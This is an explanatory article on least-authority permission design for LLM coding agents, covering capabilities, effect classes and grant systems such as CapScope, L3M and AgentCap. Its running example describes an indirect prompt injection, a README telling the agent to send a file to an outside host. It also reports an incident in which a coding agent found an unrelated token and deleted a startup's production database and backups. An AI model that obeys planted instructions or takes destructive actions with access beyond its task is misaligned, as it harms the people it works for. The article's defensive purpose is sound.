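# Capabilities, effect classes and least authority for LLM agents: choosing between coarse and fine permissions

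## Why do LLM agents hold more power than their tasks need?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that turns some of the model's text into actions on a person's behalf, such as reading and editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. The agent's permissions determine which of those actions it can take. A coarse permission covers a whole kind of action, such as writing files, while a fine one covers a single folder, command or web host. Coarse permissions are easy to state and check, but they fit few tasks well, because granting one allows actions nobody asked for and denying it blocks work the user wanted.

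Many agents run with all the power of the account of the person who launched them, before anyone has chosen between coarse and fine permissions. This arrangement is much older than LLMs, and the main terms for discussing it come from computer security papers published between 1966 and 2003.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

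The model proposes each action and the harness carries it out, so ordinary code can refuse an action before it happens. The range of actions the model can propose depends on its tools. Codex, for example, has a shell tool that runs commands on the user's machine, which covers nearly everything a person could do from a terminal. Codex runs this tool in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network. The sandbox doesn't cover tools that the user adds through MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, a common way of connecting outside services. According to Bolin, those tools are responsible for enforcing their own limits.

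### A wrong fee in a billing library

Suppose a developer maintains a billing library that miscalculates one fee, and asks a coding agent to fix the error. The agent has to read the repository, edit `src/billing/fees.py`, run the tests with `pytest` (a Python testing program) and look up one documentation page on the web. An outsider has also planted an instruction in the repository's README to send a file to an outside host.

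The developer starts the agent from a terminal, with no further limits. The fix and the account then compare as follows.

| What the fix requires | What the developer's account allows |
|---|---|
| Read the files in the repository | Read every file the developer can read, including private keys and other projects |
| Edit `src/billing/fees.py` | Change or delete every file the developer can change |
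| Run `pytest` | Run any installed program, and any script the agent writes |
| Fetch one documentation page | Contact any host the network lets the machine reach |

The difference between the two columns is excess authority. Nobody decided to grant it. It came with the account.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this kind of power ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix call that opens a file. The program passes a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. When the agent tries to open the developer's private key, the operating system checks the permissions of the same account as when it opens `fees.py`, and so allows both.

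Programs run with more access than they need partly because of carelessness and partly because of how they are given files. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) compares two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which could do its job with access to nothing else.

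An agent is a more extreme case of `cp`. The developer asks it to fix the fee without naming any files, so the agent has to find out which ones matter. Giving it access to everything is the easiest way to make sure it has what it needs. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2004) makes the same complaint about programming in general, where common practice is to grant excess authority to keep things working.

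### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the standard account of how a program's excess power can be misused. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. The company's billing information was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the licence, and the output overwrote the billing information.

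Hardy found no faulty line in the compiler. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given write. The staff added a system call to switch between them, but some applications soon needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rule for when a program could open a file had grown to fourteen boolean operators. Each new allowance opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

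In the billing library, the README names the file and the host, and the developer's account provides the access. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the system writes text that the system later processes and treats as an instruction. It is possible because the agent loop's harness appends the README's contents to the same prompt that holds the developer's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this with attacks on databases, which programmers can prevent with parameterised queries. These guarantee that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. An LLM has no equivalent, since it only predicts the next token (the next fragment of text) from everything in the prompt. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but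 David C considers an LLM an "inherently confusable" one.

The model's own judgement is therefore a poor boundary, even when that judgement is good. Developers can train models to rank the user's instructions above anything in the data, and can mark outside text as data before the model reads it. David C accepts that such measures make injection less likely, but warns readers about products that claim to stop it altogether. An attacker can reword the planted line any number of times, and only one version has to work. In the worst case, the attacker can then do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. David C therefore emphasises deterministic safeguards outside the model.

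Letting the model decide what is permitted is unsafe, because text that might mislead it about an action would also mislead it about the permission. There is still a case for letting it choose among permitted actions, since it can take into account much more of what the developer wants than a fixed rule can. For example, a capable model will often recognize that a billing fix doesn't require uploading files.

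### Damage without an attacker

The field's best-known design principles come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, states that every program and user should operate with the least set of privileges necessary for the job. The main reason it gives is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, even when no intruder is involved.

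In April 2026, for example, PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Jacobs's TechSpot report, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent erased the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the event to 24 April and reports that it began with a routine task in the staging environment, which is used for testing.

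In an account relayed by bubbles.town, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. He says PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing custom web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes, without a confirmation step. The deletion also erased the backups because they were stored in the same volume. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups, according to the news aggregator Particle.news.

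Crane has an interest in how blame is divided among his own company, Cursor and Railway, so his account calls for some caution. If it is right, there was excess authority in two places. The agent could read a credential that its task did not require, and a credential meant for managing domain names could destroy a database. Removing either excess would have prevented this deletion. A person watching the screen probably would not have stopped it in nine seconds.

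### An access list and a capability for one file

An access control list, one of two traditional ways to record who may do what, is stored with the file it protects. The list for `fees.py` lets the developer read and write the file and lets the build server read it. When a process tries to open the file, the operating system looks up the process's account in the list. The agent runs under the developer's account, so it gets the developer's access, as does every other program the developer starts. The list has no entry for this agent during this task. An administrator could create a separate account for the agent, which would help separate it from other programs but wouldn't separate one run from the next. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated individual processes as separate subjects.

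With capabilities, the record of access rights is kept with the holder. The agent's process would receive a reference to `fees.py` that permits reading and writing, but no reference to the developer's private key. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term in 1966 in a design for a hypothetical operating-system supervisor. In that design, each computation has a list of capabilities, and each entry points to an object and specifies what the computation may do with it. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it.

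A capability both identifies an object and authorises its use, so Hardy saw capabilities as the solution to his compiler's problem. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. The user could not then make the compiler write to the billing file just by knowing its name.

Using capabilities with an agent takes one more step, because a model can only emit text and its tool calls still contain file names and web addresses. The harness, or something beneath it, has to look those names up among the capabilities it holds for the agent instead of in the developer's whole file system. Then a README that mentions a host doesn't give the agent access to it. Here a capability is a right, held by or for the agent, to cause one kind of effect on stated resources. Text that the model reads can't create or expand that right.

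Miller and colleagues reject the common textbook view that access control lists and capabilities are one table, read by column or by row, because the two kinds of system have different rules for changing the table. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model that the two differ fundamentally, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

The word "capability" can mislead because Unix systems also have "POSIX capabilities", a fixed set of flags. One of them lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine. Miller and colleagues class these flags as coarse-grained and consider them insufficient by themselves for least privilege, since a flag can't be limited to a single file. An agent permission to write files, with no limit on which ones, is much like such a flag.

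### What the agent can cause through `pytest`

Carefully chosen permissions achieve little if some actions bypass them. Complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, requires the system to check every access to every object. This is hard to achieve for a coding agent, because a check on the file-editing tool misses a shell command that makes the same edit, and a check on shell commands misses anything an MCP tool does without using the shell.

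Approving a program also does not cover what the program does next. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, meaning what a program may do directly to an object, from authority, which includes the effects it can cause through other programs. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission to read it directly.

Suppose the developer now limits the agent to writing `fees.py` and running `pytest`. The tests import `fees.py`, so `pytest` executes whatever the agent has written there under the developer's account. The agent could add a few lines to `fees.py` that open a network connection and send a file out. It would therefore have the authority to use the network without having permission to do so.

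Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether the 1975 principle meant least permission or least authority, and saw an enormous difference between the two. Least authority means that a program cannot, by any route, cause effects its task doesn't need. The two-item grant fails that test. It would pass only if the limits applied to `pytest` and to everything `pytest` starts.

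## What is an effect class, and how is a tool call assigned to one?

Removing an agent's web tool doesn't stop `pytest` from opening a network connection. A grant that withholds network access has to cover both routes, so the harness needs names for what actions do, separate from the names of the tools that do them.

An effect class is a named kind of change or access, such as reading files, writing files or reaching the network. The harness assigns every tool call to one or more classes. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) formalize this in *Authority Is Not a String* for CapScope, a permission layer they built on the open-source coding agent Pi. Each tool has an effect type, and a capability pairs an effect type with a scope. The capability covers a call if the types match and the call's arguments fall within the scope. Pi's four tools need only three types: Read for `read`, Write for both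 `write` and `edit`, and Exec for `bash`, which runs shell commands.

### Tool names, system calls and risk scores

An effect class stays the same when the set of tools changes. If someone adds a third editing tool to Pi and gives it the type Write, existing grants and refusals for writing apply to it at once, whereas a list of permitted tool names would need a new entry.

System calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, are too low-level to serve as effect classes. An editor may make separate calls to open, write and rename a file just to save `fees.py`. On Linux, the same call can write bytes to a file or to a network connection. The developer cares a great deal about that difference, but the call's name doesn't show it.

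A risk score estimates how dangerous an action is, and the kind of effect is only one of its inputs. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for shell commands that assigns both a semantic class and a risk score. The classes include read-only access, network action and destructive operation. Each class has a base score between 0 and 1, which particular flags and targets can raise. The checker takes a weighted sum of this score and three others, which rate the paths involved, any match with known dangerous patterns and the structure of the command. It then compares the total with two thresholds to decide whether to allow the command, warn about it or deny it. An edit to `fees.py` and an edit to a system-wide startup file are both writes, but the second scores much higher because of its path. Classes are easier to use as permissions, because a developer can sensibly decide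 that an agent may write files in a repository, while it's much harder to say what a permission for all actions scoring below 0.4 would mean.

The agent runtime in *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) rates the impact of a tool call as 0 for a read-only query, 1 for a write and 2 for a deletion. The tool's author sets the value, which can vary with the arguments, and the runtime compares it with a ceiling that the model can't change. The check is very simple, but a single scale can't separate different effects of similar severity. For example, a ceiling of 1 lets the agent edit `fees.py`, but it also lets the agent use a tool that sends files if that tool's author rated it 1. KAIJU relies on its other checks, including a list of permitted tool names, to tell the two apart.

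### When two actions have the same effect

In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) say that two actions *a* and *a′* should count as the same for security purposes, or "effect-equivalent", if and only if Effects(*a*) = Effects(*a′*). Their example is data leaving a system, which can happen through email, HTTP, a browser, a shell or another agent. They conclude that complete mediation has to cover the whole effect class, not just one tool name.

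To follow the instruction in the README, the agent could attach the file to an email, put its text in an HTTP request or run `curl`, a command-line program for transferring data. Blocking the email tool stops only the first.

Taken literally, the definition is very strict. An email may leave a copy in a sent-mail folder and an HTTP request doesn't, so their effects are not quite equal. They become equal if the description of an effect records only that the file's contents reached the outside host. Someone has to choose that level of detail. Effect classes are coarser still, because edits to `fees.py` and to a test file have different effects but both count as writing. A permission system needs to put actions with the same effect in the same class, since an agent could otherwise get around a refusal by switching tools.

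CapScope only partly meets this requirement, because its effect type depends on the tool alone. Opening a file with `read` counts as Read, but searching the same file with `grep` through the shell counts as Exec. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that `grep`, `find` and `ls` may inspect paths outside an agent's Read scope. They advise anyone who needs confidentiality to sandbox the shell's file access as well.

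### From two classes to two dozen

The number of effect classes depends on the decision they have to support. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only two groups of tools, because it mainly checks whether a lasting change follows from the user's request. Query tools read external state and return it. Effect tools send information, modify resources or otherwise change something outside the agent, and each call to one must pass an authorisation check. TraceGrant also separates "authority-bearing" arguments, which determine what the effect reaches, from payload. A recipient, file path or payment amount is authority-bearing, while the text of a message is payload.

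This division works less well for web requests. Fetching a documentation page is a query, but the request leaves the machine, and an agent influenced by the README could put a file's contents in the URL. Liao and colleagues leave the confidentiality of payload content to other controls.

L3M, an agent runtime from a team at Amazon, has many more classes. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 principal ones. Four cover the version-control system Git: inspecting a repository, committing locally, fetching from a remote copy and pushing to one. Reading files in the agent's own folders is a separate class from reading files anywhere else. Every agent gets five basic classes, which cover its own files, a store for its data, a view of the other agents and the clock. The rest require a specific grant. L3M shows the model only the tools whose classes the grant covers.

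Applied to the fee repair, the four vocabularies give the following results.

| Step | TraceGrant | CapScope | KAIJU | L3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Query | Read | 0 | FsRead |
| Edit `fees.py` | Effect | Write | 1 | FsWrite |
| Run `pytest` | Effect | Exec | Set by the tool's author | Shell |
| Fetch the documentation page | Query | Exec | 0 | Net |

CapScope has no network class, and Pi's four tools include no web tool, so the agent would have to fetch the page with a shell command. Running the tests and contacting a host then have the same type, and only the scope can distinguish them. In L3M, a developer can grant Net without Shell, or Shell without Net, before considering scopes. This requires writing more definitions, and the developer has more distinctions to understand.

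### Who assigns the class

In CapScope, a fixed table maps tools to effect types, and in KAIJU, each tool's author declares its impact. Both methods depend on someone describing the tool correctly. If a file viewer also uploads usage statistics, a harness that classifies it only as a reading tool would fail to catch the upload.

L3M derives the classes from the tool's code instead. It is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each effect class is a set of operations, and a tool's code can reach the corresponding part of the outside world only through those operations. A tool's footprint is the set of classes its code uses. The web-fetching tool, for instance, uses only the network class, so it can't write a file. If a programmer bypasses the classes and writes to a file directly, the tool doesn't compile.

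Each operation also requires a token, L3M's form of capability, which specifies the scope. For the network class, the token lists the hosts the agent may reach.

These guarantees depend on a small amount of trusted code. Only a short list of modules may contact the operating system directly, and an automated check on every build looks for other code that does so. Eisenach and colleagues note that this check isn't a proof. A footprint also doesn't describe what a separate program does after the tool starts it, which makes the shell a problem.

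### Whether the harness can undo the effect

L3M classifies effects along a second dimension, reversibility, to decide which calls need review. In a review, a second model judges the call before it runs, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree after a short exchange.

Each effect class has an undo ceiling, which is the most that the harness can promise to restore. There are four levels, numbered here from 0 to 3:

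- 0, read-only: the effect changes nothing.
- 1, reversible: the harness can restore what was there before.
- 2, agent-reversible: the harness can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the effect.
- 3, irreversible.

A tool's level is the highest in its footprint, which is the weakest ceiling. A tool that both reads and writes files has levels 0 and 1, so it counts as level 1. The four levels correspond to review tiers called jail, tame, feral and wild.

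Scope can then lower the tier. If tokens limit the reach of every class in the footprint, the tool is at most tame, however hard its effects are to undo, because a person already approved that reach when setting the scope. If the tool's level is *u*, its tier is min(*u*, 1) when tokens bound every class, and *u* otherwise.

| Tool | Undo ceiling | Does a token limit its reach? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
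| `File_write` | Reversible (1) | Yes, to the agent's folders | Tame |
| `Git_push` | Irreversible (3) | Yes, to named remote repositories | Tame |
| `Shell_run` | Irreversible (3) | No | Wild |

`File_write` would be tame even without the scope rule, because the harness saves the old contents before each write. If the agent breaks `fees.py`, rewinding the session restores the earlier version, as long as Git hasn't discarded the saved copy. `Git_push` starts at level 3, because the harness can't take back what it has sent to another machine. Its token names the permitted remotes, which lowers it to tame. `Shell_run` has neither protection, so under L3M's default settings every call to it goes to review.

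The level for each class is declared, although L3M records evidence for it. For example, the file-writing class has a proof that undoing a write restores the previous contents, assuming Git returns the bytes it stored. An irreversible rating needs no evidence because it is the most cautious one. A tool can be declared harder to undo than its classes imply, but L3M will not start if a tool is declared easier to undo than they imply.

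Reversibility also differs from harm. Reading a file outside the agent's folders changes nothing on disk, yet L3M rates it irreversible, presumably because nobody can undo a disclosure. A tame tool can also do serious damage. Suppose a tool reads a file and posts its contents to a web host. Its footprint has levels 0 and 3, so it starts out irreversible, but tokens that bound both classes make it tame. If the network token names only the documentation site, the tool can't reach the host in the README. If the developer granted access to any host, the tool could send the file there without review. Eisenach and colleagues accept this, and say that L3M allows a person to grant both the source code and the whole network.

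Under the same rule, deleting a cloud storage volume would count as tame if a token limited the deletion to certain volumes. At PocketOS, a token limited to the staging volume would have protected the production database, but one covering all the company's volumes would have let the deletion run unreviewed. Whether it is safe to lower the tier therefore depends on the token's scope.

### The shell

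Most tools do roughly the same thing each time, but a single shell call can have almost any effect. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* reproduces a shell tool's description, which gives the side effects as "anything the command does", including file creation, network calls and package installs. The harness with this tool doesn't track which files a command has changed. *ShellVis* (2026), a paper on live programming for shell scripts, also lists writing to the clipboard, altering running processes and printing a document. Assigning every shell call to an "execute" class therefore gives the harness little information about what a particular call will do.

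One approach is to parse the command and classify its parts. CapScope, for example, rejects commands that insert the output of one command into another. It splits a compound command into segments, removes redirections and compares each segment's program and arguments with an approved list. Permission for `pytest` covers `pytest tests/`, but `pytest && curl <address>` is allowed only if `curl` is also on the list.

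This works only if the checker and the shell interpret the text in the same way. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, proposes that a harness should approve a command automatically only if it reads the command exactly as the shell will. His own harness, Crewroom, failed when he tested it against that rule. A command's effects can also depend on the state of the machine. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, found that the checkers of eight production coding agents each misjudged some commands.

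Designers can instead accept some errors from a checker and try to keep them rare. On a balanced test set, CARE wrongly flagged 0.91% of harmless commands. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, was 85.64%. These figures imply that it caught about three in four dangerous commands, which makes it useful for warnings but weak protection against an attacker who can keep rewording the README.

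Even a perfect parser could not determine the effects of running `pytest`, because the command's text doesn't show what code the tests will run. Bouras and colleagues use the same example to explain why CapScope still needs a sandbox around the process.

A sandbox limits what the command can do, so the harness doesn't have to predict it. If `pytest` runs with no network access and can write only inside the repository, the harness can treat the call as reading, writing in that folder and using the processor, whatever the code contains. A planted line in `fees.py` can still damage the repository, but it can't send a file out directly. The documentation lookup then needs a separate web tool with its own network capability. For effects that a sandbox can't safely simulate, *ShellVis* suggests that the system detect the effect, pause the command and show the user what is about to happen. The user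 could approve the effect, or supply the expected response by hand so that the script could continue without it.

A harness can also assume the worst about a tool call. L3M treats every shell call as irreversible and unbounded, even though its shell is sandboxed and has no network access. Eisenach and colleagues measured the effect of reviewing these calls on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, using Claude Opus 5 with three attempts per task. Shell calls made up about a quarter of all tool calls. Reviewing them made no statistically significant difference to the success rate, but it added roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens per attempt. Around 90% of the reviewed calls were ultimately judged safe.

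Removing the shell avoids this expense, but the agent completes less work. L3M solved 41.7% of tasks in at least one of three attempts with a shell and no review, and 27.0% with only tame tools. The paper describes this as about two thirds of what the shell delivers, although successful attempts fell further, from 34 to 18. The harness was untuned and the set of tasks was small. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% of the tasks with its permission checks turned off, so much of the gap between L3M and an unrestricted agent has causes other than the missing shell.

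## How does a grant decide whether an action runs?

The fee repair needs the effect class Write for only one file, so the harness has to check the scope of each call as well as its class. CapScope's rules for this cover authority from its creation to its use.

### Mint, Derive and Invoke

Bouras and colleagues write a capability as Cap[*e*, φ]. Here *e* is an effect type and φ is a scope predicate, a function that takes a call's arguments and returns true or false. The capability covers a call to tool *t* with arguments *a* when

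eff(*t*) = *e* and φ(*a*) is true,

where eff(*t*) is the tool's effect type. For Write, φ tests whether the path lies at or below a permitted folder or file. It first resolves `..` and symbolic links (files that point to other files), so that an agent can't reach a forbidden file by a roundabout path. For Exec, φ tests whether each part of the command begins with an approved program and arguments. The harness keeps each agent's capabilities in a store, Σ, outside the model's context.

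Mint creates the authority for a task. If *P* is a trusted policy and *I* is trusted input, then

*D* becomes *D* ∪ *P*(*I*).

*D* is the task's ceiling, the set of capabilities that bounds every agent working on the task. It starts empty. To fill it, CapScope makes a separate model call whose only inputs are the developer's request and the names of the project's files. The model proposes the permissions the task will need, and ordinary code validates them and freezes the result. No agent has read a file at this point, so the planted line in the README can't affect the ceiling.

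Derive gives capabilities to a sub-agent, which is an agent that another agent starts for part of the task. A capability *c′* = Cap[*e*, φ′] is no broader than *c* = Cap[*e*, φ], written *c′* ⪯ *c*, if φ′(*a*) implies φ(*a*) for all arguments *a*. In other words, *c* permits everything that *c′* permits. If the request for the sub-agent is the set *C′*, the harness installs

Σ_sub = {*c′* ∈ *C′* : *c′* ⪯ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}

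and drops the rest. It drops an excessive request completely instead of trimming it. If the ceiling allows writing only to `fees.py` and the request is for all of `src/`, that request gives the sub-agent no write access at all. To make this less likely, CapScope first adds the reads and writes that the sub-agent's role normally requires, then filters the completed request. When a sub-agent delegates further, its own store takes the place of *D*.

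For Invoke to run a call to tool *t* with arguments *a*, Σ must contain a capability Cap[*e*, φ] such that eff(*t*) = *e* and φ(*a*) is true. If it does, the harness executes the call and appends the output to the agent's context. Otherwise, the harness returns a refusal. The decision doesn't depend on why the model proposed the call or whether the text that prompted it was trustworthy.

Only Mint can add authority, so every call that runs must trace back to trusted input. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar property by induction. The user's original grant satisfies it, and each delegation preserves it because a child's grant must fit within its parent's. DelegateGuard's capabilities also limit an action's purpose, the kinds of data it may move, where it may send that data and how many levels of delegation may follow.

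### The fee repair with three agents

Suppose an orchestrator diagnoses the billing fault and delegates the rest. A runner runs the tests and a patcher edits the code. CapScope has no network class, so the orchestrator looks up the documentation page with `curl`. These capabilities would be enough:

| | Read | Write | Exec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task ceiling | Whole repository | `src/billing/fees.py` | `pytest`; `curl` followed by the documentation page's address |
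| Orchestrator | Whole repository | None | `curl` followed by the documentation page's address |
| Runner | `tests/` | None | `pytest` |
| Patcher | `src/billing/` | `src/billing/fees.py` | None |

CapScope makes an exception for the first agent in a task, the orchestrator, by letting it grant permissions it doesn't have. The orchestrator can't write to `fees.py`, but it can permit the patcher to. The orchestrator's store limits its own calls, while the task ceiling limits what it can grant.

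Invoke then gives these results:

| Agent | Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read `README.md` | Runs, and the planted instruction enters its context |
| Orchestrator | `curl` followed by the outside host's address | Refused, because the command doesn't begin with an approved one |
| Runner | `pytest tests/` | Runs |
| Runner | Edit `fees.py` | Refused, because the runner has no Write capability |
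| Patcher | Edit `fees.py` | Runs |
| Patcher | Edit `src/billing/../../README.md` | Refused, because the path resolves to a file outside the scope |

The runner's refused edit shows why each agent has its own store. An attacker might plant an instruction in the test output, for example to set the fee to zero. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow edits to `fees.py`, so it would also let the runner make that change.

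The separation isn't complete, because the runner could report the instruction to the orchestrator, which might pass it to the patcher as part of the job. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the orchestrator has authority over `fees.py` without having permission to write to it. Bouras and colleagues report that some injections in their experiment still succeeded by influencing delegated subtasks.

### Where the authority is held

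CapScope's stores are tables in the harness. A hook, code that the harness runs before each tool call, looks up the calling agent's table and can block the call. The model still refers to files by name, so Bouras and colleagues describe CapScope as a reference monitor, a component that checks each access, rather than a system in which the agent itself holds capabilities. This design is fairly easy to add to an existing agent. The harness has to keep separate state for each agent and let the hook block calls. Pi already did both, so they didn't need to change its internals.

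L3M builds the check into the code of the tools. As Eisenach and colleagues describe it, authority passes through four stages:

1. A grant records which kinds of authority the agent has, such as network access or a shell.
2. When the agent starts, the harness creates a token for each kind of authority in the grant, and none for the others.
3. The harness offers the model only those tools whose effect classes the tokens cover.
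4. The tool passes its token to the code that makes the system call, which checks the scope again.

For the documentation lookup, the grant would name the documentation site, and the harness would create a network token containing that host. Only the module that defines the token's type can create one, so code elsewhere can't create a token for a different host. If the model calls the tool with the README's host, the tool checks the address against the token's list and rejects the call before sending anything. Running `pytest` is harder to limit because the grant's shell setting is either on or off.

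L3M also has a machine-checked proof about delegation. A function called `restrict` takes a parent's grant *p* and a proposed role *r*, and returns what the two have in common. The theorem is that

restrict(*p*, *r*) ≤ *p* for all *p* and *r*,

so a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts. This covers every possible pair of grants, which testing could not. When a parent asks for more than it has, the harness refuses the request outright, whereas CapScope would start the sub-agent with whatever remained after filtering.

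The result doesn't extend directly to a whole tree of agents, because a descendant's grant can exceed the root agent's stored grant. Eisenach and colleagues give an example in which a child receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. Their theorem therefore allows for these additions at each level. It also covers cases where a grandparent later enlarges an agent's grant, as long as the grandparent's own grant covers the addition, so an agent can end up with more access than its immediate parent. A human can enlarge a grant beyond these limits, but the theorem doesn't cover grants that a human changes.

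AgentCap creates authority when the agent needs it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place a wrapper between the agent and its MCP tools. The model proposes a call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine then issues a signed token if seven conditions hold:

- AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent for earlier suspicious behaviour.
- The requested capability is in the policy's catalogue.
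- Sensitive arguments have support from a trusted source.
- The policy allows the capability for the declared intent.
- The agent's trust score, which falls after refusals, is high enough.
- The agent already holds any prerequisite capabilities in the same session.
- The new capability would not complete a forbidden combination.

The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource, intent, expiry time and number of calls. A separate gateway verifies the signature and confirms that the token is still valid, has calls remaining and matches the agent and its request. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call, and the agent must first hold a token for checking the balance. Issuing a token took a median of about 67 microseconds and verifying one took about 80, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

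A policy for the fee repair could issue one such token for the documentation page and mark the host as a sensitive argument. The documentation host would pass if the developer named it in the request, but the outside host would fail because it appears only in the README. The declared intent gives much less protection because the model supplies it, so a misled agent could describe any web request as a documentation lookup. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the intent to tie a token to an approved purpose and don't treat it as evidence that the call is harmless.

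AgentCap's tokens can also pass from one agent to another, but with less freedom to narrow them. If a parent's token has action *a*, resource *r*, budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child's token must satisfy

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

An orchestrator with a token for writing to `src/` can give the patcher fewer calls or less time, but it can't limit the patcher to `fees.py` unless the policy's author defined that narrower resource in advance.

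A macaroon, another kind of signed token, lets its holder add restrictions of any kind. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use macaroons to pass authority between agents. The issuer computes a signature from a secret and a request number, and each agent that narrows the token uses the previous signature as the key for the next:

sig₀ = HMAC(secret, "rid=123")
sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "domain=projects")
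sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "op=read")

HMAC is a keyed hash that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An agent that receives the token with sig₂ can add another restriction, but it would need sig₁ to remove "op=read", and it can't work out sig₁ from sig₂. The issuer knows the secret, so it can recompute the chain and verify that every restriction is still there.

An agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting the issuer, whereas OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a web standard for delegation, requires a request to a central identity service each time. Veski and colleagues found that narrowing a macaroon was 30 times faster in their measurements. The speed difference matters when many agents delegate across a company's services, but it would hardly affect three agents fixing a fee on one machine.

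An agent might steal another agent's signed token by copying it. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) ties each token to one agent and checks on every call that the caller is that agent. The broker is only about 160 lines of Python, and in the paper's tests it blocked token theft and three other attacks that the default runtime allowed.

| | CapScope | L3M | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
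| Form of authority | Entries in the agent's table | Typed values that tool code must pass | Short-lived signed tokens |
| When the harness creates it | Before any agent reads the repository | When the agent starts | When the agent proposes a call |
| What prevents forgery | The model can't edit the table | Code that forges a token doesn't compile | The signature |
| What delegation can narrow | Paths and commands | Any part of the grant | Calls, time and further delegation |

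For the fee repair, a table is probably enough, because one harness both creates the permissions and checks them. Typed tokens also protect against mistakes by tool developers, but they have to use a language and build process that enforce the types. Signatures are most useful when one component issues a permission and another checks it.

### Absent tools and refused calls

An L3M agent without shell permission is not offered a shell tool, so there is normally no call to refuse. CapScope's hook acts after the model has proposed a call.

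According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code rule that denies `Bash` removes the shell tool from the model's context, while a rule that denies `Bash(rm *)` leaves the tool available and blocks matching commands.

Removing a tool can prevent a lot of wasted work. In CapScope's experiment, agents proposed the injected action in 34 runs and tried it repeatedly in 27 of them. Refusing a call can be more helpful than removing the tool when the agent has a legitimate goal. AgentCap returns the reason for a denial, so the agent can look for a permitted alternative.

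A harness can't remove a tool that the agent needs for some calls but not others. The orchestrator has to fetch one page, so it needs a way to fetch, and the harness must check each address. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for such checks in the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let a developer limit the available tools, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy that refuses anything not allowed. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a call that changed the payout account to an attacker's. Developers can add the missing check, so the finding doesn't show that every application built with these frameworks is vulnerable.

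The harness must look up the tool name in every call and reject the call if the lookup fails. Hiding a tool's description is not enough to prevent its use, because models sometimes call tools that nobody registered. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this problem.

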